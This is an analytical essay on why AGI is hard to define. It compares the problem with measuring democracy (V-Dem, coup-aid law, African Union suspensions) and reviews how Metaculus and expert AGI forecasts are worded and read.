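The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the trouble with treating AGI as a milestone is that nothing in particular follows from reaching it. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb affected the war at once. They expect AGI to have neither a clear threshold nor an immediate effect. Before a capable model changes the economy much, companies have to build products around it, train their workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computers.

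Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each kind of definition has a fatal flaw. A definition based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, depends on the world as much as on the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle. Definitions based on inner workings, such as real understanding, are hard to check. Definitions based on test scores are easier to check, but they encourage companies to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. So they conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

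Astra's launch fits their prediction that no one would learn what to do from a company's announcement of AGI. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, called Astra "Proto-AGI" the next day. But he argued in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) that a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition. On that view, schools have the same work to do whether or not Astra qualifies as AGI.

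However, Narayanan and Kapoor go too far if they mean that no level of ability is a milestone. A hacker can use a model the day it becomes available, without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company's Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled" global cybersecurity, and that many policymakers have recently become more open to acting. He has an interest in making the model sound important, but if he is even roughly right, a new ability had consequences within months, and nobody had to decide whether to call the model AGI.

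Yoshua Bengio takes a similar view. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to be the next big breakthrough, and wants scientists to test for dangerous capabilities, which AI may already have. His view is compatible with the ten-domain definition of AGI that he helped write, which scores each ability separately.

### Amodei's substitute

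Amodei avoids the term himself. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he calls AGI imprecise and complains about its "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model that

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing;
- can do anything that a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and does it better than the most capable humans;
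- works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary;
- has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
- can run as millions of copies on the computers that trained it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with the copies working separately or together.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is not obviously freer of science fiction.

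Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), explaining that a discussion of AI's risks should begin by specifying the level of AI in question. The definition serves that purpose well because readers know from it that he means software, that the bar is very high and that there will be many copies. He can then discuss what would happen if such a system existed.

The definition would be much harder to use for deciding whether powerful AI has arrived. One of Amodei's examples is proving unsolved mathematical theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) covered the announcement as a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software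 that checks every step of a proof, then certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has therefore met that part of the standard, but Amodei's examples also include writing extremely good novels, and people can argue forever about which novels qualify. Somebody also has to decide which fields are "relevant" and how many make "most". They would also have to decide what counts as Nobel level in mathematics, programming and engineering, which have no Nobel Prizes.

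AI Snake Oil also objects that the definition mixes capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which depends on what people let it do. If Anthropic disconnected a model from the internet, the model would stop being powerful AI but would be just as intelligent. Amodei could reply that he cares about consequences, and a disconnected model would have fewer. That is reasonable, but then nobody could tell whether a model was powerful AI by testing the model alone.

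Amodei doesn't need the term when he writes about regulation. He proposes that frontier AI models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that their release should be blocked or reversed if they don't meet high safety standards. An inspector could apply this rule without deciding whether Amodei's "country of geniuses" had arrived.

### Would other words do better?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, prefers "transformative AI". Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*, in the newsletter jasmi.news, quotes the definition as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term avoids comparing AI with humans, since a system could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. But people might not recognise the transition until long after it began. Narayanan and Kapoor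 note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. People would also disagree about how much of the change AI had caused.

Toner suggests "superintelligence" for anyone who wants one word for AI far beyond today's. She admits that the word is vague too, but thinks superintelligence is still distant enough that the vagueness doesn't matter. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, objects that superintelligence may not be far away in fields where answers can be verified.

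People argue about what counts as superintelligence much as they do about AGI. Suppose a model far exceeds every human at mathematics and programming but can't run a small office for a week. It isn't superintelligent by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, which requires far exceeding human abilities on "any conceivable task". The philosopher Nick Bostrom requires greatly superhuman performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so someone who isn't interested in running offices might say the model qualifies. Toner's rough definition is AI that is far smarter than humans in "most or all ways", so the answer depends on how one counts ways of being smart. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence will have to settle this argument.

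Toner would rather name specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that could obtain energy and chips without human help. She also suggests more vivid descriptions, like a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

| Term | What people can still dispute | When they could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Which fields count, and whether internet access and computing power are part of the standard | Partly before release |
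| Transformative AI | How large the change is, and how much of it AI caused | Probably years afterwards |
| Superintelligence | How far beyond humans, and at how many tasks | Partly before release |
| Fully automated AI research | Whether people who set goals and approve budgets are still doing research | As it happens, mostly inside the company |
| Energy output growing tenfold a year | Very little | Far too late for a warning |

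The clearest milestone in the table is also the least useful as a warning. People preparing for advanced AI will have to accept some vagueness or rely on narrower measurements. The newer terms are still worth having, because listeners learn much more from "automated AI research" than from "AGI".

### What would people lose?

Sometimes a speaker doesn't want to be specific. Simon Willison, a software developer, defends the vagueness of "AGI" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to explain to the public that chatbots are not the all-knowing machines of science fiction, and "ChatGPT isn't AGI" did this in three words. He didn't think the accuracy of that statement was "even up for debate". People do debate it now, which makes his example weaker, but he was right that people can learn something from a word nobody can define exactly.

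Governments may need rough terms most when they have little knowledge to plan with. A finance minister can ask what AGI would do to income tax without knowing the exact threshold for AGI, and a minister who waited for researchers to agree on one might start planning after the change. Sun worries that talk of AGI encourages people to keep asking whether it has arrived. She compares it to talk of climate "tipping points", which she thinks makes people swing between complacency and doom. But a rough common target can also help people act together. The north-star paper concedes in a footnote that strong agreement may be crucial for collective action on problems such as climate change.

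Dropping the word could also hide disagreements about values. *What Do We Mean When We Say "Artificial General Intelligence?"* (Iyer, 2024) describes an earlier argument by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who also co-wrote the north-star paper, that people should openly debate the political and ethical choices in definitions of AGI. Amodei's other substitute for AGI, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", favors some kinds of work over others, as OpenAI's charter does, but it sounds so technical that fewer people will think to ask why it leaves out nursing.

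In the slides for their north-star paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues say that contested ideas aren't a problem "unless people ignore these tensions". In the paper, they cite scholars who call privacy an essentially contested concept and think disagreement helps it adapt to new technology. This supports giving the term "AGI" a smaller role rather than dropping it.

### Where the word still works

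"Curing cancer" is a similar phrase, because cancer is many diseases and people could argue about what would count as curing it. A charity can still raise money for a cure, and a student can choose a career in the hope of finding one. If someone asks what they mean, they can explain, and any misunderstanding has usually done little harm. But a health service that promised to pay a company for "curing cancer" would probably end up in court. A sensible contract would name the disease, the trial and the survival rate.

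"AGI" is useful in the same way. People can use it to start a public debate about machines that do most mental work, as long as they get more specific when the debate turns to dates or policies. Researchers can also call AGI their goal, as DeepMind's founders did, provided they don't expect the whole field to share it.

The term "AGI" is too ambiguous to settle what parties owe each other. Two parties can sign an agreement about AGI while meaning different things by it, and they may not find out until one of them stands to lose money, when each has a reason to insist on the definition that favors it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly avoided some of this trouble by defining AGI, in a private agreement, as systems that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to verify than general intelligence, but a company might reach that figure with a narrow system that is very good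 at selling advertisements.

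## How is democracy measured and written into law when its meaning is disputed?

Political scientists score countries for democracy every year, and American law cuts off aid to a government when its army overthrows an elected leader. Both practices began while the meaning of democracy was still disputed. The measurements have worked fairly well, but the law has worked less well, mainly because officials have often avoided applying it.

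The most ambitious measurement is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project with its headquarters at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, cite Gallie, call democracy an "essentially contested term" and see no consensus on its meaning beyond "a vague notion of rule by the people". So they publish a separate index for each of five conceptions:

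- *Electoral* democracy makes rulers answer to citizens through regular elections.
- *Liberal* democracy also protects individuals and minorities, through civil liberties, courts and limits on the executive.
- *Participatory* democracy also involves citizens directly, for example through referendums and civic groups.
- *Deliberative* democracy also requires leaders to decide by respectful, reasoned debate about the public good.
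- *Egalitarian* democracy also gives all social groups the same practical ability to use their political rights.

The group found two more principles in the literature, majority rule and the inclusion of political minorities. The two often conflict, and the group could not find a defensible way to measure either fully.

### From small questions to a score

The indices are built from answers to more specific questions than "How democratic is Kenya?" V-Dem breaks democracy into 531 indicators, most of them narrow. One rates election violence by people outside the government on a scale from 0, for widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, to 4, for none. A 2 means limited outbreaks lasting a day or two in a small part of the country.

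Research assistants look up plain facts, such as who had the right to vote. V-Dem sends questions that need judgement to people who know the country, aiming for at least five per question. Normally at least three of the five must be citizens or permanent residents. The project turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. It keeps its experts' names secret because a government might punish them or try to influence their ratings.

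Experts can agree about what happened in an election and still give it different scores, because they may interpret words such as "somewhat" and "almost" differently. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country and invites all of them to rate *vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone who reads a vignette has the same information, so different scores show that people use the scale differently. If one expert rates an election 3 and another rates it 2, but the first also scores most vignettes a point higher, they probably agree about the election.

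V-Dem makes this correction for every question with a statistical model adapted from educational testing. The model estimates where each expert draws the line between answers and how reliable each expert is, then combines the ratings. V-Dem publishes the resulting estimate with a range that, under the model, has a 68% chance of containing the true value. The range is wider when experts disagree or when few of them rated the country.

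V-Dem also asks its experts how they understand democracy. When it tested whether experts' opinions and backgrounds predicted their ratings, the only consistent pattern was that experts rated their own countries more harshly. This suggests that people with different conceptions of democracy can give similar answers to a narrow question, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure a contested concept. However, three-quarters of the experts have PhDs, and their shared training may explain some of the agreement.

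The dispute over values also affects how V-Dem combines the answers. Its electoral index has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression and the right to vote. Half of the index is a weighted average of these, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The other half is their product, which is zero if any component is zero. A country that is perfect except that only half of its adults may vote would get 0.94 from the average alone, 0.50 from the product alone, and 0.72 from V-Dem's compromise between them.

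V-Dem builds each of the other four indices with the formula

score = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

where E is the electoral index and C is whatever is distinctive about the conception, such as the quality of debate. The researchers chose the exponent so that a country with an E of 0.5 and a perfect C scores exactly 0.5. A country with superb public debate and no electoral democracy at all would score only 0.25.

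V-Dem takes a side in one old argument, since its researchers would not call a regime without elections democratic "in any sense", a view that Gallie considered a Western confusion. But they publish all the components of their measures, compare them to a Lego set, and expect others to reassemble them differently.

They also tested several alternative formulas for the electoral index. The resulting scores correlated with the official ones at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and differed mainly in their average level. The choice of formula therefore has little effect on how countries rank, but it could easily decide whether a country passes a fixed threshold, which a legal rule usually needs.

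### Yes, no and adjectives

The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues wanted a measure that needed as little judgement as possible. *Democracy and Development* (2000) classifies each country as either a democracy or a dictatorship. To count as a democracy, a country must elect its chief executive and legislature and have more than one party. Power must also have changed hands under the same electoral rules.

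Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) points out that expert judgement is partly subjective, which makes a rule based on whether power has changed hands attractive. But the rule can't distinguish a party that keeps winning fairly from one that would refuse to leave if it lost. Przeworski's group classified Botswana as a dictatorship because its governing party had never lost. The party lost in 2024 and handed over power, which suggests that the country had been more democratic than its classification implied. The group knew that its rule would produce such errors and preferred them to guessing what a government would do if it lost.

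Other scholars kept the word "democracy" and qualified it. David Collier and Steven Levitsky's "Democracy with Adjectives" (1997) examined the hundreds of subtypes that scholars had invented as more countries began holding elections in the late twentieth century. Some, like "parliamentary democracy", are kinds of full democracy. Others, like "limited-suffrage democracy", describe a country that lacks some feature of full democracy. Collier and Levitsky called these *diminished subtypes*. A writer can use them to say exactly what is missing without claiming that the country is fully democratic.

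People who write about AI have started adding adjectives in the same way, with terms like "minimal AGI" and "Proto-AGI". This helps only if the adjective is informative. Readers can tell what a "limited-suffrage" democracy lacks, but not what Astra lacks when it is called "Proto-AGI".

### How closely do the measures agree?

Across all countries and years, the main indices agree quite well. V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.85 with Polity, an American rating of how governments exercise authority, and at 0.90 with the political rights score from Freedom House, an American advocacy group. *Relationships between democracy measures* reports a typical correlation of 0.82 between pairs of yes-or-no measures, although a dataset by Przeworski is among the few that match the others poorly.

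These figures are less reassuring than they look, because easy cases contribute so much to them. Any sensible measure will put Norway far above North Korea. Vaccaro concludes in *Comparing Measures of Democracy* that the measures are only weakly interchangeable, and have become less so since the 1980s. Switching measures may change a researcher's conclusion, so Vaccaro advises checking results against several when theory gives no good reason to prefer one.

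The United States in 2020 was a hard case. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, scored the country +5 at the end of that year, one point below its threshold for a democracy. Freedom House took off three points but still rated it "Free". The table combines Polity's scores with three others that the Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares.

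| Rating of the United States | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 81 | Free |
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |
| Polity (−10 to +10) | +5 | +8 | 0 | Not a democracy |

The four raters agree that American democracy had declined by 2025 but disagree about how much. A reader who saw only one of the ratings could believe that democracy ended in 2020 and returned a year later, or that hardly anything happened. The raters disagree partly because they measure different things. V-Dem's liberal index gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, and V-Dem found that legislative and judicial limits had fallen to their lowest levels in over a century. A reader who cares mostly about elections has reason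 to be less alarmed than one who cares mostly about courts. Timing also matters, since Polity's 2025 score describes the country as of January 20, the day Donald Trump returned to office.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, does not give countries an overall score. It publishes separate values for five attributes, according to The Loop's *How to measure democracy*. Separate values are more informative, but some people will still want a single verdict. Even V-Dem sorts countries into categories for its annual report, and its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

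### Avoiding the word "coup"

Although a researcher can publish four ratings and leave readers to consider them, an official deciding whether to send money needs one answer.

Since the 1980s, American appropriations laws have restricted aid after military coups. The current clause, Section 7008, bars most direct aid to a government if the military deposes a "duly elected" leader or plays a decisive role in a coup against one. Aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. The drafters avoided defining democracy by choosing an event that is usually much easier to recognise. But they didn't define "duly elected", and the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) notes that the clause sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has occurred.

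In July 2013 Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The Obama administration wanted to keep sending aid, and it declined to say whether a coup had taken place rather than argue that none had. "We will just not say," an unnamed official said in a press report that Coptic Solidarity reposted. According to a transcript on Lawfare, the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, told reporters that the law "does not require us to make a formal determination" and that making one was not in the national interest.

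A critic writing for the Council on Foreign Relations replied that the law has no exception for presidents who govern badly or become unpopular. He disliked the law's inflexibility but thought Obama should have asked Congress for a waiver instead of ignoring the law. Later that year the administration withheld most military aid anyway. Arab News reports that officials told congressional aides they had quietly decided to respect the ban, while still refusing to use what the aides called "the C word". Congress then passed a special provision allowing conditional aid to Egypt despite the coup clause.

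A better definition of "coup" would not have helped much, because most people could see what had happened in Cairo and the administration's lawyers found a way to avoid saying whether it was one.

In other cases officials did argue over the wording. After soldiers forced out the president of Honduras in 2009, the State Department called it a coup but not a "military coup", because the legislature and courts had endorsed it. When Niger's army removed the president in 2010, the department noted that he had extended his own rule, which suggested that he was no longer "duly elected", so the dispute about democracy became a dispute over the meaning of "duly". The government suspended aid in both cases, but because it never invoked the clause, it could restart programmes whenever it wanted.

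Niger's army overthrew another elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on July 26, 2023. The Biden administration delayed formally finding that this was a coup because Niger was important to American counterterrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup* (2023). It paused nearly $200 million of aid on August 5 and made the finding on October 10. The EastAfrican's *US says Niger military staged coup, slashes aid* (2023) puts the total cut at more than $500 million. Some aid had stopped before the finding, so the delay mostly gave the administration more time before the legal restrictions made aid hard to restore. A second article on Lawfare points out that the law applies based on the facts, whether or not the government says "coup". But someone in the government still has to assess those facts, and Congress hadn't said when.

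Congress added a waiver shortly before the Niger coup, hoping to make the clause's use more consistent and transparent. The Secretary of State can now find that a coup happened and still continue a particular programme on national security grounds. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, for maritime security aid to Gabon. This is better than the 2013 arrangement because officials no longer have to choose between denying an obvious fact and losing every programme the clause covers. There have been too few cases to tell whether the waiver has made officials more candid.

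### The African Union's rule

The African Union has a more carefully written rule. Its *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* lists five kinds of "unconstitutional change of government". Three are coups, mercenary attacks and rebel takeovers against democratically elected governments. The other two cover rulers who refuse to leave after losing a fair election or who change the constitution in ways that undermine the democratic transfer of power.

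The charter also makes the Peace and Security Council, a body of member states, responsible for deciding. When the Council observes such a change and diplomacy has failed, it "shall suspend" the country immediately. The charter also bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore democracy. On paper, the charter fixes most of the defects in the American clause.

The council has often acted as the charter intends. It suspended Guinea-Bissau immediately after a coup in November 2025. *Crise politique en Guinée-Bissau* (Bassene, 2026) reports that the chair of the African Union's executive commission denounced the transitional authorities' postponement of elections from December 2026 to November 2028. The council also suspended Madagascar in 2025, although the country's constitutional court had transferred power to the colonel who took over and protesters had welcomed the army.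 The Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, declined to suspend Madagascar over the same events.

By contrast, the African Union's Peace and Security Council did not suspend Chad in 2021, when a military council seized power after President Idriss Déby died on the battlefield in April and bypassed his constitutional successor. The Peace and Security Council had held back from suspending countries before, including Sudan in April 2019, but Amani Africa's *A moment of reckoning for the AU in Chad* says this was the first time it had failed to call a military seizure of power unconstitutional. American officials didn't call the takeover a coup either. Chad's neighbours supported the new rulers and feared that a suspension would make the country less stable, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *AU balancing act on Chad’s coup sets a disturbing precedent*.

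The council has been even less consistent about letting countries back in. Mamady Doumbouya led Guinea's 2021 coup, won its presidential election in December 2025 and took office in January 2026. Within a week, the council congratulated him and lifted the suspension, even though the charter bars coup leaders from such elections. Saeed and Weldemariam, in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*, blame the lack of a stable standard for deciding when constitutional order has returned. The charter is vague on that point, telling the council only to lift sanctions once the situation "is resolved", but its ban on coup leaders is clear, and the council overlooked it. Naming a decision-maker makes evasion easier to see because people know whom to blame, but it doesn't give the decision-maker a reason to act.

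### Lessons for AGI

None of these rules were written for AI, so applying them to AGI takes some guesswork. The V-Dem approach seems the easiest to borrow. A project could score AI systems separately on doing paid work, matching each human faculty and learning new skills. It would ask narrow questions, like whether a model can keep a small company's accounts for a month without help, and publish the range of answers. The ten-domain test already does some of this, but only for one conception of AGI.

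Publishing rival measures of AGI together would also help, as it does with measures of democracy in the United States. Readers would learn more from seeing that a model did very well on puzzles and poorly on office work than from hearing only that it was or wasn't AGI. Journalists might still quote whichever number suited the headline, but other people could check it against the rest.

If a legal or financial outcome depends on the answer, the rule should name who decides, by when, and what happens if they say nothing. The last part is the easiest to forget. Under the coup clause, aid continued if officials said nothing, so those who wanted it to continue had no reason to speak. They would have a reason if restrictions began automatically after 60 days unless somebody published reasons against them.

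The decision also should not rest only with people who stand to lose from it. The Obama administration didn't want to lose its influence in Egypt, and the African Union's members had to keep dealing with Chad as a neighbor. A company that would face new restrictions if its model counted as AGI has a similar reason to avoid finding out. A company can also be biased the other way, because announcing AGI early may bring it customers or investors. An outside assessor would help with both problems. Something like the American waiver would help too, because it lets an official admit that a threshold has been crossed without accepting every consequence at once.

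### Where the comparison breaks down

Democracy is easier to measure than AGI in several ways. Even when people disagree about the present, they can usually point to past examples of democracy. In Pew's March 2026 survey, only 24% of Americans said their democracy is a good example for other countries, but another 68% said it used to be. AGI has no past examples to point to. V-Dem's researchers can also check a surprising score against what historians know about the country, while AI has no similar record.

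Vignettes might partly solve this, because experts could rate imaginary systems, such as one that proves new theorems but forgets every conversation overnight. Their answers would show where each expert draws the line, though not who draws it in the right place. They might also show that two people who disagree about Astra would agree about most other systems.

The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem. V-Dem's researchers began writing their questions in 2009, ran a pilot in 2011 and finished their first round of data collection in 2013. They now update the data once a year. AI models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to scoring almost perfectly on it in about six months. A questionnaire that took four years to prepare would mostly cover abilities that every leading model already had, and even an annual report could be badly out of date. People who measure AI would have to replace their questions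 often, which would make it harder to compare scores from year to year.

AI is also easier to hide. V-Dem's researchers point out that even a secretive government can't conceal that it held an election, whereas a company can keep its best model private for months. Many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that make them, and V-Dem's rule against close ties to the people in power would exclude most of these employees.

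Testers can give an AI model the same task many times and change one thing at a time, as ARC Prize did with Astra's memory, whereas nobody can rerun an Egyptian election with a different army. Such experiments should make the narrow questions about AI easier to answer than V-Dem's, at least for models that outsiders can test, but they don't help with deciding how much each answer should count.

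## How should forecasts of AGI be asked and read?

Unlike V-Dem's experts, who rate existing countries, people who forecast AGI need a rule for judging a system that nobody has built yet, and some don't write one. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026* with nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the ninth was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction, since it is the only one of the nine without a definition.

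Benaich usually grades his own predictions strictly. He marked the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. AGI had already arrived a month before Benaich made his prediction if Huang is right, but the prediction could easily fail if Walsh is right.

### The two Metaculus questions

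The best-known forecasts with written rules come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has four criteria, as does a harder question about "general AI".

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
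| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a word such as "it" refers to | At least 75% on every subject in a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics section, read from images of the pages | A correct first answer to 90% of interview-level programming problems |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |

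For both questions, a single unified system has to meet all four criteria, so a company can't qualify by bundling a chatbot with a separate program that plays Atari. The weak criteria are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the general ones only have to be achievable by some people. Metaculus used to call any system that met the weak criteria "an artificial general intelligence". It later changed the label but kept the criteria much the same.

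Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money betting market that copies the general question. It resolves as soon as somebody demonstrates a system that meets every criterion, a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them all, or the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Metaculus's administrators also judge whether a Turing test was good enough.

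These rules specify who decides better than the American coup clause does, but they set no deadline for the decision. They also let a developer settle the question with a press release, if people believe it. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" would not be enough, because the statement must address these four criteria. The official date will be the day somebody first publicly described the successful system, so a committee meeting in 2029 could conclude that general AI arrived in 2027.

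### Why did the weak date move back?

The table below shows how the median forecasts have changed. A median is the date by which the forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 2022 figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about a forecasting tournament.

| Source and date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
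| *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| The Decoder, 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Metaculus, March 2025 | 2026 | |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | February 2027 | |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
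| Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, December 2026 | | April 2030 |

Neither question had resolved by its last entry in the table. The forecast date for the general question fell very quickly at first. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it had been mid-2057 a year earlier. After that initial fall, the date hardly moved for about three years, although AI improved greatly.

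The weak date is stranger. It moved more than a year later between March 2025 and June 2026, though forecasters can't have thought that AI was getting worse at school mathematics. A more likely explanation is that nobody had shown one system meeting all the criteria, and the dates people had expected for such a demonstration kept passing.

A rough calculation supports this. In June 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on weakly general AI arriving by November 20, 2025, a 50% chance on February 2027 and a 75% chance on December 2029. Suppose that November passes without its arrival and forecasters learn nothing else. The new median splits the remaining 75% in half, at the 62.5% point of the old forecast. That lies halfway between February 2027 and December 2029, in about July 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was June 23, 2028. Other news must have affected the forecast too, but the median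 can move back by more than a year without any bad news about AI.

### Which criteria are in the way?

The written exams are probably not the obstacle. Models that solve open problems in mathematics will do well on the SAT, although they could fail on a technicality. The rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet may well exceed that limit.

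*Montezuma's Revenge* is a more awkward requirement. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the "unified system" rule as reasons to bet against. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general model can work out unfamiliar games, but *Montezuma's Revenge* also needs quick reactions. Few companies also have much reason to test their best model on a game from 1984.

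*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weak criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who notices a weakness can keep asking about it, whereas an exam stays the same while developers improve their model. Metaculus's administrators have also read the criterion strictly, because judges in earlier Loebner contests asked chatbots Winograd questions.

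The Turing test also requires the machine to hide some of its strengths. A judge could ask for the product of two ten-digit numbers and become suspicious if the answer came instantly. A company that wants to sell a fast and knowledgeable assistant has no reason to make it slow and forgetful, so a model might do most office work and still fail the test.

The general question is harder to satisfy in one respect than many current definitions of AGI, because it requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. Those definitions leave out physical tasks, so AGI as they define it could arrive years before a robot assembles the car. But the question is easier than some definitions in another respect, because a system could meet all four of its criteria without remembering anything from one day to the next.

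Bettors in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak. The market's creator worried that a model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might pass. So which way to adjust the date in a Metaculus-based headline such as "AGI by 2030" depends on what the reader cares about. The date may be too late for someone who cares about office work and too early for someone who cares about learning.

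### Two questions, 69 years apart

In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones were about what would be possible, not about when employers would start using the machines.

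The median answers were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap to the definitions.

But the definitions alone can't justify the gap between 2047 and 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047, they could do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive at the same time or earlier.

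The organisers randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the gap doesn't come from optimists answering one and pessimists the other. Most plausibly, the questions make people imagine different things. "Every task" may suggest a very clever computer, while "every occupation" may suggest a surgeon or a kindergarten teacher. The organisers also asked the occupation group about particular jobs before asking about all jobs, which probably made the difficulties easier to picture.

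This suggests that a precise definition is not enough. Both definitions were fairly precise, and the respondents were experts. If they had been given only one of the definitions, their forecast would have looked like the considered opinion of the field.

### What are the 2026 forecasts about?

Recent forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people might mean when they give a timeline, from a system with particular abilities to the death of every human. The events in the next table are more alike than these six, but no two are the same.

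| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 |
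| AI Futures Project, November | *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November | *Minimal AGI*: an agent can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
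| Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |

Legg's figures come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Hassabis's come from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis sounds slightly more cautious, but the two might agree completely about how AI will develop, because they may have different milestones in mind. To pass the "Einstein Test" Hassabis has proposed, a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. Legg's milestone is much easier, since most people couldn't pass that test.

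That explanation doesn't work for the panel and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The panel's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while the group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the very best. The group's milestone is harder in this respect, yet the group thinks it could well arrive two decades earlier. The panel does add conditions about cost and commercial availability, and it answered six months before the group published its forecast. But the two probably really disagree about the speed of AI progress, and their different wording partly hides how much.

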